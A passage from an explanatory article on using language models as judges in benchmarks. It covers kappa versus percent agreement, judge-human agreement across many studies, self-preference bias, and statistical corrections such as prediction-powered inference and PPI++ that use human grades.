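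Halving the width of a range takes four times as many answers. Estimating kappa in the mixed set to within 0.05 would take about 870 answers. These calculations treat the answers as independent. If the sample contains many models' answers to the same few questions, the judge may repeat one misunderstanding across all of them, and the real uncertainty will be greater.

### Which way the errors go

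For a benchmark score, the direction of the judge's mistakes matters as much as their number, but percent agreement and kappa don't show direction. In the mixed set, the judge passes 20 answers that the person fails and fails 10 that the person passes, so the judge's pass rate is 65 percent and the person's is 60. If the 20 and the 10 were swapped, the judge's pass rate would be 60 percent and the person's 65. Percent agreement would still be 85 percent and kappa still 0.68, although the judge's pass rate would now be 5 points too low instead of 5 points too high.

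A judge can have a low kappa and still report an accurate pass rate. In the skewed set, the 15 mistakes in each direction cancel out, so the judge and the person both have a pass rate of 90 percent. If all 30 disagreements were instead answers that the judge passed and the person failed, the judge's pass rate would be 97.5 percent and the person's would be 82.5 percent. Percent agreement would not change, but kappa would rise from 0.17 to 0.22, because the agreement expected by chance is lower when the graders' pass rates differ. Feinstein and Cicchetti also described this effect, as a second paradox of kappa.

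Percent agreement limits how far apart two graders' pass rates can be. If the graders disagree on 15 percent of the answers, their pass rates can differ by anything from 0 to 15 points, and either grader's rate can be the higher one. When Thakur and colleagues compared judges with people on trivia questions, even judges with a Scott's pi above 0.80 gave some models scores up to 5 points away from the human scores. The small judge Gemma 2B scored some answering models higher than people did and others much lower.

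Percent agreement and kappa for a whole sample also pool the answers of all the models under test. In the mixed set, both figures would be the same whether the judge's 20 undeserved passes were spread evenly across the models or all went to a model from the judge's own family.

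## How closely do model judges agree with people in practice?

On short factual questions with reference answers, the best judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another. On open-ended questions, judges usually agree with people less often, but people also agree less often with one another.

### Trivia questions with reference answers

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues chose an easy task so that disagreements would reflect the judges' weaknesses rather than unclear questions. Nine models (GPT-4 Turbo and eight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral) answered 400 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. Eleven model judges saw the reference answers and marked each reply "correct" or "incorrect". Three people marked 1,200 of the replies, and on average each matched the majority of the three 98.5 percent of the time, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. These figures slightly overstate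 human agreement, because each person's own mark counted towards the majority.

Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo were the best judges, each with a pi of 0.87 or 0.88. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80 percent of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. Even some judges with more than 90 percent agreement gave a model a score over 10 points away from the human score.

The table shows the percentage of answers marked correct for five of the nine models.

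| Answering model | People | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 72.3 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 60.8 | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 56.5 | 64.8 | 59.0 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56.0 | 55.5 | 54.5 |

As a judge, Llama 3.1 70B came within 2 points of the human score for eight of the nine models. It scored the other, Llama 2 13B chat, 8 points too high, which moved it from eighth place to sixth. GPT-4 Turbo showed no sign of favoring its own answers, though it had little opportunity to, because it was grading short answers against a reference. It scored its own answers 1.5 points lower than people did, and the other models' answers about 1 point lower on average.

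Incomplete answers caused many of the model judges' mistakes. The human graders had instructions to fail an answer that gave only part of the required information, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI" in a list of Tudor monarchs. When judging one model's wrong answers, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98 percent of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34 percent of the incomplete ones.

A judge can rank models well without scoring them accurately. A simple program that passed any reply containing a reference answer had a pi of 0.64 and scored every model 10 to 22 points too low. It still ranked the nine models in the same order as people did, except for one swapped pair. But the scores people gave ranged from 56 to 91.5, and such a crude method might not separate models that are closer together.

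### The same judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues compared 21 model judges with human labels in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, where people choose the answer they prefer or call a tie; 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, where one answer is known to be better. The table gives percent agreement and Cohen's kappa for six of the judges.

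| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.51 | 96.4%, 0.84 | 95.6%, 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.49 | 95.6%, 0.88 | 94.3%, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.47 | 66.4%, 0.28 | 89.2%, 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, 0.46 | 81.2%, 0.61 | 94.0%, 0.88 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8%, 0.43 | 86.8%, 0.72 | 92.0%, 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8%, 0.38 | 69.6%, 0.37 | 90.1%, 0.80 |

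Judges that score similarly on MT-Bench can differ greatly on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Some of this reshuffling means little, because fifth and fifteenth place on MT-Bench were only 0.03 of kappa apart. Llama's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench is more serious, since it suggests the model often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, which may have lowered the models' scores on such problems.

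A judge that gives consistent verdicts does not necessarily agree with people. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on repeated runs of the same MT-Bench comparisons, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1. But it changed its verdict in 19 percent of MT-Bench comparisons and 37 percent of JudgeBench comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

### Why 84.9 percent becomes 0.51

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge on MT-Bench, yet its kappa there is far below its percent agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three roughly balanced verdicts: first answer, second answer and tie. But with that much chance agreement, 84.9 percent would give a much higher kappa:

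(0.849 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

For 84.9 percent agreement to give a kappa of 0.51, chance agreement would have to be about 69 percent. One of the three verdicts would have to make up more than 80 percent of both the judge's and the people's choices, which is impossible if the verdicts are balanced.

The two figures probably cover different sets of comparisons. Percent agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.51 means the judge agreed with people on about 67 percent of all pairs. If people called a third of the pairs ties, the judge agreed with them on only about a third of those ties.

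The original MT-Bench study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reports agreement both ways, which supports this explanation. These are its figures for the first question in each conversation.

| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Chance | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4's figures from 2023 are almost the same as those for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. Better judges can't raise agreement much when people disagree this often. With ties included, agreement between two people corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, so Gemini's kappa of 0.51 is roughly as good as a person's. The comparison is approximate because the earlier study also counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers were shown in the opposite order.

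Judges may also call fewer ties than people do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 was allowed to call a tie, including when both answers were poor, but did so for only 4.25 percent of single-question conversations. It agreed with people about clear winners more often than a method that scored answers by their individual facts did, but it also picked the opposite winner from people more often, 1,102 times compared with 817.

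### Agreement between people as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.51 is respectable on MT-Bench but would be poor on trivia questions. A fairer standard is how well people agree with one another on the same answers. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to 54 model judges and 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained human graders and every model judge compared each answer with a reference answer and gave full, partial or no credit. The average kappa between pairs of human graders was 0.80.

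For each judge, the researchers calculated kappa with each person separately and averaged the three results. This avoids the advantage a judge gains from being compared with a consensus. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 0.81. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.77, and the chat version of GPT-5 reached 0.72, slightly below the small Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the judges met the researchers' standard for agreeing with people about as well as people agreed with one another, or better.

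Mixtral also wrote some of the answers it graded, so even a slight bias toward its own answers could explain its 0.01 lead over the human figure.

BLUEX v2, the benchmark of Brazilian entrance exams, shows a wider gap between judge and people. Two human reviewers agreed on 94.5 percent of 200 single-criterion marks (kappa 0.82). The judge, Sabiá-4, agreed with one reviewer on 89.5 percent (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87 percent (kappa 0.64), so it disagreed with each of them about twice as often as they disagreed with each other.

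Most of Sabiá-4's mistakes were lenient. Santos and colleagues consider leniency preferable to strictness in a benchmark meant to rank models. But a lenient judge tends to help weak models most, because they leave more criteria unmet, which narrows the differences between models' scores. The researchers revised the judge's instructions over several rounds by studying its disagreements with human marks. If the marks they studied included any of the 200, agreement on new answers may be lower.

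Four other studies, including *EUDAIMONIA*, cover a wider range of tasks. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and people work out which multiple-choice option a model had meant when it gave a rambling answer instead of a letter. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, and *NormasTCU* (2026) rates how relevant Portuguese documents are to a search.

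| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Lwowski, option chosen | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, undesirable behaviour | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, what happened to the disputed claim | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| *NormasTCU*, relevance (weighted kappa) | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.53 |

In the first three studies, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, although the level of agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.96. *NormasTCU* is the exception. Its judges agreed much better with one another, at 0.63 to 0.91, than with people. Some pairs of judges were the same model with two different prompts, which raises the upper end of that range. Even so, the judges seem to have applied a common standard of relevance that people did not use.

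A judge said to perform at "human level" may still agree with people less often than they agree with each other. In *RouterWorld* (2026), which tests systems that choose a model for each request, the judge agreed with the majority of six people on 92 percent of 150 answers. Its kappa was 0.84, the same as Fleiss' kappa among the six, and *RouterWorld* concludes that the judge is as reliable as a person. But pairs of those people agreed 95 percent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.89. Since a majority is usually easier to match than one person, the judge was probably somewhat less reliable than a person.

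### One average over seven criteria

A single kappa for a whole rubric can hide a judge's poor performance on one criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Four models replied to 16 messages adapted from published case descriptions. Two people marked the 64 replies on seven yes-or-no criteria, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their differences.

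Three other models acted as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the agreed human marks, and Kimi K2 had 0.56. The majority vote of all three had a kappa of 0.74, but this varied by criterion. It was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 on whether the reply encouraged or embellished the user's delusion.

The criterion with the low kappa covers some of the most dangerous replies. When a user described magical powers and hostile forces, one model suggested creating a protective barrier. An evaluator who saw only the overall figure of 0.74 might trust the panel to catch such replies.

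Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define than a missing referral. They report agreement between the two human graders only for all criteria together, so it's unclear whether people also found embellishment hard to grade. The graders had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so even a high kappa would not show that the model judges agreed with experts.

### What raises and lowers the figures

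Krumdick and colleagues' experiments showed that reference answers raise model judges' agreement with people, especially on questions the judge can't answer itself. Clear criteria also raise agreement. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, two people reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, but 0.54 on what happened to the disputed claim.

Agreement also depends on how much the answering models differ in quality. In the original MT-Bench study, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70 percent of pairs when the two models were similarly good and on nearly all pairs when one was much better. Testing a judge mainly on pairs where one model is much better may therefore overstate how reliably it can compare the leading models.

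The mix of marks also affects kappa. The judges in *EUDAIMONIA* and BLUEX v2 both agreed with a human grader on about 87 percent of marks, but kappa was 0.71 in *EUDAIMONIA* and 0.64 in BLUEX v2. From these figures, chance agreement works out to 54 percent in *EUDAIMONIA* and 64 percent in BLUEX v2.

Agreement can depend as much on the choice of labels as on the judge. In a medical test by Hasan and Lwowski, judge and human had a kappa of 0.84, and most of their disagreements were about whether a rambling reply gave no answer or several contradictory ones. Merging those two labels, which made no difference to the researchers' analysis, raised kappa to 0.95.

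### How little some of these figures rest on

Many of these checks use few answers. *EUDAIMONIA* used 90 replies, and the two people in each pair disagreed on 10 of them. Two more disagreements would have brought agreement between people down to the judge's level. Hasan and Lwowski's kappa of 0.91 between people comes from 40 answers with two disagreements. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts mark 135 submissions. The judge's kappa fell within the range for pairs of experts on all three criteria, but on one of them that range was wide, from 0.62 to 0.88.

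Sabiá-4's kappa of 0.69 in BLUEX v2 is based on 200 marks. If those marks are independent, the uncertainty range is about 0.56 to 0.82. The true range is probably wider, because all the marks come from 11 subquestions. Santos and colleagues also report no sign that the judge favoured any model family, but the sample had about 40 marks for each of five models, enough to reveal only a large bias.

In the original MT-Bench study, which collected about 3,000 human votes, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85 percent of pairs, excluding ties. But GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than people gave it, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. The study could not determine whether the models preferred their own answers, because the data were limited and the judges also favoured some other models.

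## How can human grades correct the judge's scores and reveal favouritism?

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. A judge from A's family marks all 2,000 answers. It passes 92 percent of each model's correct answers, but it passes 25 percent of A's wrong answers and only 10 percent of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 552 of 600 | 552 of 600 |
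| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 100 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Score according to the judge | 65.2% | 59.2% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The judge scores A 6 points higher than B, although the two models are equally accurate. If people also marked every answer without mistakes, they would agree with the judge on 88 percent of the answers, with a kappa of 0.75. That counts as "substantial" agreement, but neither figure shows that A's score is too high. Calculating kappa separately for each model gives 0.68 for A and 0.82 for B, but a judge that was too harsh on A could produce the same pattern.

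If a judge agrees with human graders on 88 percent of answers, each model's score could be up to 12 points off in either direction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that two models would therefore have to differ by more than 24 points to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99 percent.

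### Comparing the judge's errors between models

Evaluators can test for favouritism directly by comparing the judge's error rates across the answering models. People mark a sample of each model's answers without seeing the judge's marks. For each model, the evaluators then calculate the share of wrong answers the judge passed and the share of correct answers it failed. They need both because a judge can favour one model either by passing more of its wrong answers or by failing more of another model's correct ones.

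Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends comparing Youden's J, the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, and reporting both rates. J alone can miss favouritism. If a judge passed 92 percent of model A's correct answers and 25 percent of its wrong ones, but 77 percent and 10 percent of model B's, J would be 0.67 for both. If both models were 60 percent accurate, the judge would still pass 65 percent of A's answers and 50 percent of B's.

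Unequal error rates show that the scores are distorted, but favouritism is only one possible cause. A's mistakes may be harder to spot. A second judge, unrelated to either model, can mark the same answers without any more human grading. If it also passes 25 percent of A's wrong answers, A's mistakes are probably harder to spot. If it passes 10 percent of each model's wrong answers, the first judge is unusually lenient towards A, as favouritism would predict.

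In Fiedler's data, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. But Mistral Large, as judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and Gemma 4 31B, a judge from Gemma's own family, scored it 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Since Mistral Large is unrelated to Gemma and made nearly the same error, family preference can't be the main cause.

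More verdicts from the same judge cannot replace human grades. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied a common statistical remedy for bias in pairwise comparisons, which assumes that a judge's choice depends on each answer's quality plus a bonus for some feature, such as length. But the verdicts look the same whether long answers are better or the judge merely favours them. Adding a point to the quality of every long answer and subtracting a point from the bonus leaves the remedy's predictions unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about how to divide a long answer's advantage between quality and bonus, and 26 times as many comparisons added none.

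Authorship is also a fixed feature of an answer, so the same reasoning applies to self-preference when a single judge makes all the comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest either checking the correction against a few answers of known quality or showing the judge the same content in a short and a long version. The second method works for length but has no obvious equivalent for authorship.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

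Once evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards from its score to the true accuracy by rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's reported pass rate. *Specificity* is the share of truly wrong answers that the judge fails, or one minus its false-positive rate:

true accuracy = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For A, the judge would mark 25 percent of answers correct if all were wrong and 92 percent if all were right, a range of 67 points. The reported 65.2 percent is 40.2 points above the bottom of that range, and 40.2 ÷ 67 is 60 percent. For B, the calculation is (0.592 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.92 + 0.90 − 1), which is also 60 percent.

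The result depends on using separate rates for each model. An evaluator who wanted to save work might calculate one specificity from both models' answers. The judge fails 660 of the 800 wrong answers, or 82.5 percent:

A: (0.652 + 0.825 − 1) ÷ (0.92 + 0.825 − 1) = 64%

B: (0.592 + 0.825 − 1) ÷ (0.92 + 0.825 − 1) = 56%

The correction has widened the false gap from 6 points to 8. With shared rates, the formula treats the whole gap as real but shrunk by the judge's mistakes, so it widens the gap to compensate, and it does so more when the judge is less accurate.

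Fiedler found the same failure on a larger scale in the biology test. With Mistral Large as judge and one set of rates for both models, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95 percent range of 19 to 49 points behind. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. Using separate rates changed the estimate to 0.2 points behind, but the range ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling error.

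Finding no significant difference in the judge's error rates between two models is not enough to justify using the same rates for both. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, and the range for that gap excluded zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers. An evaluator could treat each model's answers as a group.

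### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* is an alternative that doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It uses a *calibration set*, a random sample of a model's answers that both the judge and people have marked, to find out how much too high or too low the judge's score is on average:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers − (judge's pass rate on the calibration set − people's pass rate on the calibration set)

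Suppose people grade 250 of A's answers and pass 158 of them, or 63.2 percent, while the judge passes 170, or 68 percent. The judge's score on this sample is 4.8 points too high. Subtracting 4.8 points from its score of 65.2 percent on all of A's answers gives 60.4 percent, which is closer to the truth than the 63.2 percent from the human grades alone. The judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample contained too many good answers, and the corrected score allows for this.

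A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference between the judge's two pass rates by a weight, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the judge is poor, the weight moves towards zero and the estimate moves towards the one from human grades alone. In large samples, the PPI++ estimate is therefore never less precise than the one from human grades alone.

The table shows each method's 95 percent margin of error, in percentage points, for a random sample of 250 human grades per model. The margins are calculated from the standard variance formulas, assuming the judge marked so many answers that only the human-marked sample adds uncertainty.

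| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | ±6.1 | ±6.1 |
| Correction with separate error rates | ±6.4 | ±4.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.7 | ±3.7 |
| PPI++ | ±4.4 | ±3.5 |

For A, correcting the judge with its error rates is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples, for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also proved that no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ when marks are pass or fail.

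They also tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. In each comparison they used a tenth of the votes, between 41 and 49, to correct the judge. The 90 percent ranges for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction, which is too wide to be useful. By the usual formula, the same votes without any judge would give ranges about 23 to 26 points wide, so even with PPI++ the judges seem to have added nothing here.

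In that study, the judges' error rates also varied with the opponent. When people preferred the opponent's answer to Claude's, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 74 percent of the time if the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 44 percent if it was Qwen3-235B. Each rate is based on a few dozen votes at most, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Prediction-powered inference works well for correcting favouritism because it makes no assumption about why the judge errs. If the calibration set is a random sample of A's own answers, it measures any leniency the judge shows A. A calibration set shared between models gives only the judge's average error over both, which is 2.2 points here. Subtracting that from each score gives 63 percent for A and 57 percent for B, which leaves the false gap at 6 points.

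### When the calibration set differs from the test

The two methods fail in different circumstances. Suppose evaluators calibrate the judge on old questions, where A was 60 percent accurate, and then test A on easier ones, where it is 80 percent accurate. If its error rates stay the same, the judge passes 78.6 percent of the new answers. The error-rate correction gives the correct figure, (0.786 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.67, or 80 percent. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old average error of 5.2 points and gives 73.4 percent, which is too low because the judge's average error has changed with fewer wrong answers for it to pass.

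In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared error-rate correction with prediction-powered inference in simulations where test accuracy stayed at 50 percent while calibration-set accuracy ranged from 25 to 75 percent. The error-rate correction remained accurate throughout, but prediction-powered inference was accurate only when the two accuracies matched. They conclude that the error-rate correction is safer when the calibration set is fixed in advance and the test data keep changing.

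That advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on the calibration set and the test. Easier questions may produce more obvious mistakes, which the judge catches more often. The assumption is also doubtful when the calibration answers come from a different model, as the example of A and B shows. For a benchmark that compares models, it is better to draw a random sample of each model's answers from the test itself. The calibration set then matches the test by construction, and the evaluators can use the more precise PPI++.

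Calibrating each model separately does not fully correct the judge's scores. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with a separate calibration set for each model was the only method that put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead. It estimated 14.9 points, with a range from 5.9 to 23.7, and the true lead was just below that range. When a judge is that poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

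### How many human grades it takes

Only wrong answers show the judge's false-positive rate, so the chance of detecting favouritism depends on how many the sample contains. Evaluators need about 100 wrong answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between false-positive rates of 25 and 10 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 50 from each, the chance is about even. People have to grade the answers to find the wrong ones, so more accurate models require more human grades.

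| Accuracy of both models | Human grades needed per model |
|---|---|
| 60% | 250 |
| 80% | 500 |
| 90% | 1,000 |

Fewer human grades per model are needed when a benchmark includes several unrelated models. If A's wrong answers are compared with those of five other models, and the judge passes 10 percent of each of those models' wrong answers, about 53 wrong answers per model are enough. At 60 percent accuracy, finding that many takes about 130 grades per model. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

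Correcting the scores precisely enough to rank close competitors takes more human grading than detecting a large bias. With 250 grades per model and PPI++, the margin of error on the difference between A and B is still about 5.6 points, almost as large as the false lead. Having both models answer the same questions can reduce this margin if they tend to get the same questions wrong.

With about 200 calibration answers, half of them correct, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity gives a range about 17 points wide when the true accuracy is 60 percent. Lee and colleagues report a range less than 10 points wide for the same judge and number of answers, but in their example the judge passes 30 percent of the test answers, which is also its false-positive rate. The estimated accuracy is therefore zero, and the formula cuts off the part of the range below zero.

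Lee and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena fit that less favourable figure. GPT-4.1-mini judged six models, and a tenth of the human votes were used for calibration. The correction removed most of the bias from all six win rates. The 95 percent ranges contained the true value at least 95 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The method also lets evaluators choose how many correct and wrong answers to include in the calibration set. After a pilot of about 10 of each, it assigns more grades to the type that reduces the uncertainty most.

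*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human grades per model and treats 15 as the minimum. The paper introduces evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. Thirty grades per model may be enough for the correction to work as intended, but they are too few to show whether the judge favours one model. At 60 percent accuracy, they would include about 12 wrong answers per model. The judge would pass about three of A's and one of B's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

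Arawjo also warns against using the calibration set to improve the judge. If evaluators adjust the judge's instructions after seeing where it disagrees with people, the judge will do better on those answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Evaluators need one set of human grades for developing the judge and another for correcting it.

### How good does the judge have to be?

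Every correction uses human grades, so a judge is worth using only if it makes those grades go further. The gain depends on the correlation between the judge's marks and people's. If ρ is that correlation, PPI++ makes the human grades worth this many:

effective human grades = human grades ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − human grades ÷ all answers))

With 30 human grades, 300 answers and a ρ² of 0.4, the human grades are worth 30 ÷ 0.64, or about 47, so the judge has added the equivalent of 17. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. In simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made the human grades worth about 1.5 times as many, and a ρ² of 0.6 made them worth about 2.3 times as many. Below a ρ² of 0.2, or a kappa of roughly 0.4, the judge adds too little to justify using it.

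A judge that meets this standard still needs correcting. Arawjo gives a real example with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Scores from trained human graders showed no significant difference between the topics. A panel of six model judges agreed with the graders fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.66, but overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated those on another. A standard test on the panel's scores found a difference between topics that chance would produce about once in 5,000 times. Prediction-powered inference with 30 human-marked essays per topic removed this false finding. If the four topics had been four models, the panel would have ranked them with no basis. In Arawjo's simulations, even a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could lead to false findings about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

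Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers are, the judge can at most halve the number of human grades needed, however many answers it marks. Their proof covers every correction method that gives unbiased estimates from a random sample of pass-or-fail marks without using further information about the questions.

When a model is usually right, a judge can agree with people most of the time without being much help. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. If the judge fails five correct answers and passes five of the ten wrong ones, ρ² is 0.20, and each human grade is as useful as 1.25 grades without the judge. If the judge instead catches all ten wrong answers but fails ten correct ones, ρ² rises to 0.44 and the factor to 1.8, which is still below two.

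The limit doesn't apply to A and B, because they are right only 60 percent of the time, while the judge's marks are right 85 percent of the time for A and 91 percent for B. With the judge's help, one human grade is worth 1.9 grades for A and 3.0 for B. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for all six models when GPT-4 was the judge. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

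Choi and colleagues got worse results with recent models. They paired eight models as judges and answerers on MMLU-Pro, and in only 6 of the 56 pairs did correcting the judge take fewer human grades than marking a random sample by hand. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, correcting the judge didn't reduce the number of human grades for any pair. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its marks would have taken four times as many human grades as marking a random sample by hand. GPT-5.5 was right about 81 percent of the time, so a judge that passed every answer would have been almost as accurate. These figures also understate the human grading that correction requires, because they leave out the extra marking needed to find enough wrong answers.

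Choi and colleagues, however, used the error-rate correction, as did Lee and colleagues, who found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena beat human grades alone. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers must be right more than 85 percent of the time on each before this correction saves any human work, even in the most favourable case, where the model being graded is right half the time. PPI++ can gain something from weaker judges, so these results are partly a reason to use a different correction.

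A judge can save more human grading where marking is much easier than answering, as it often is with a reliable reference answer. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum saving rises from half of the human grades to three quarters.
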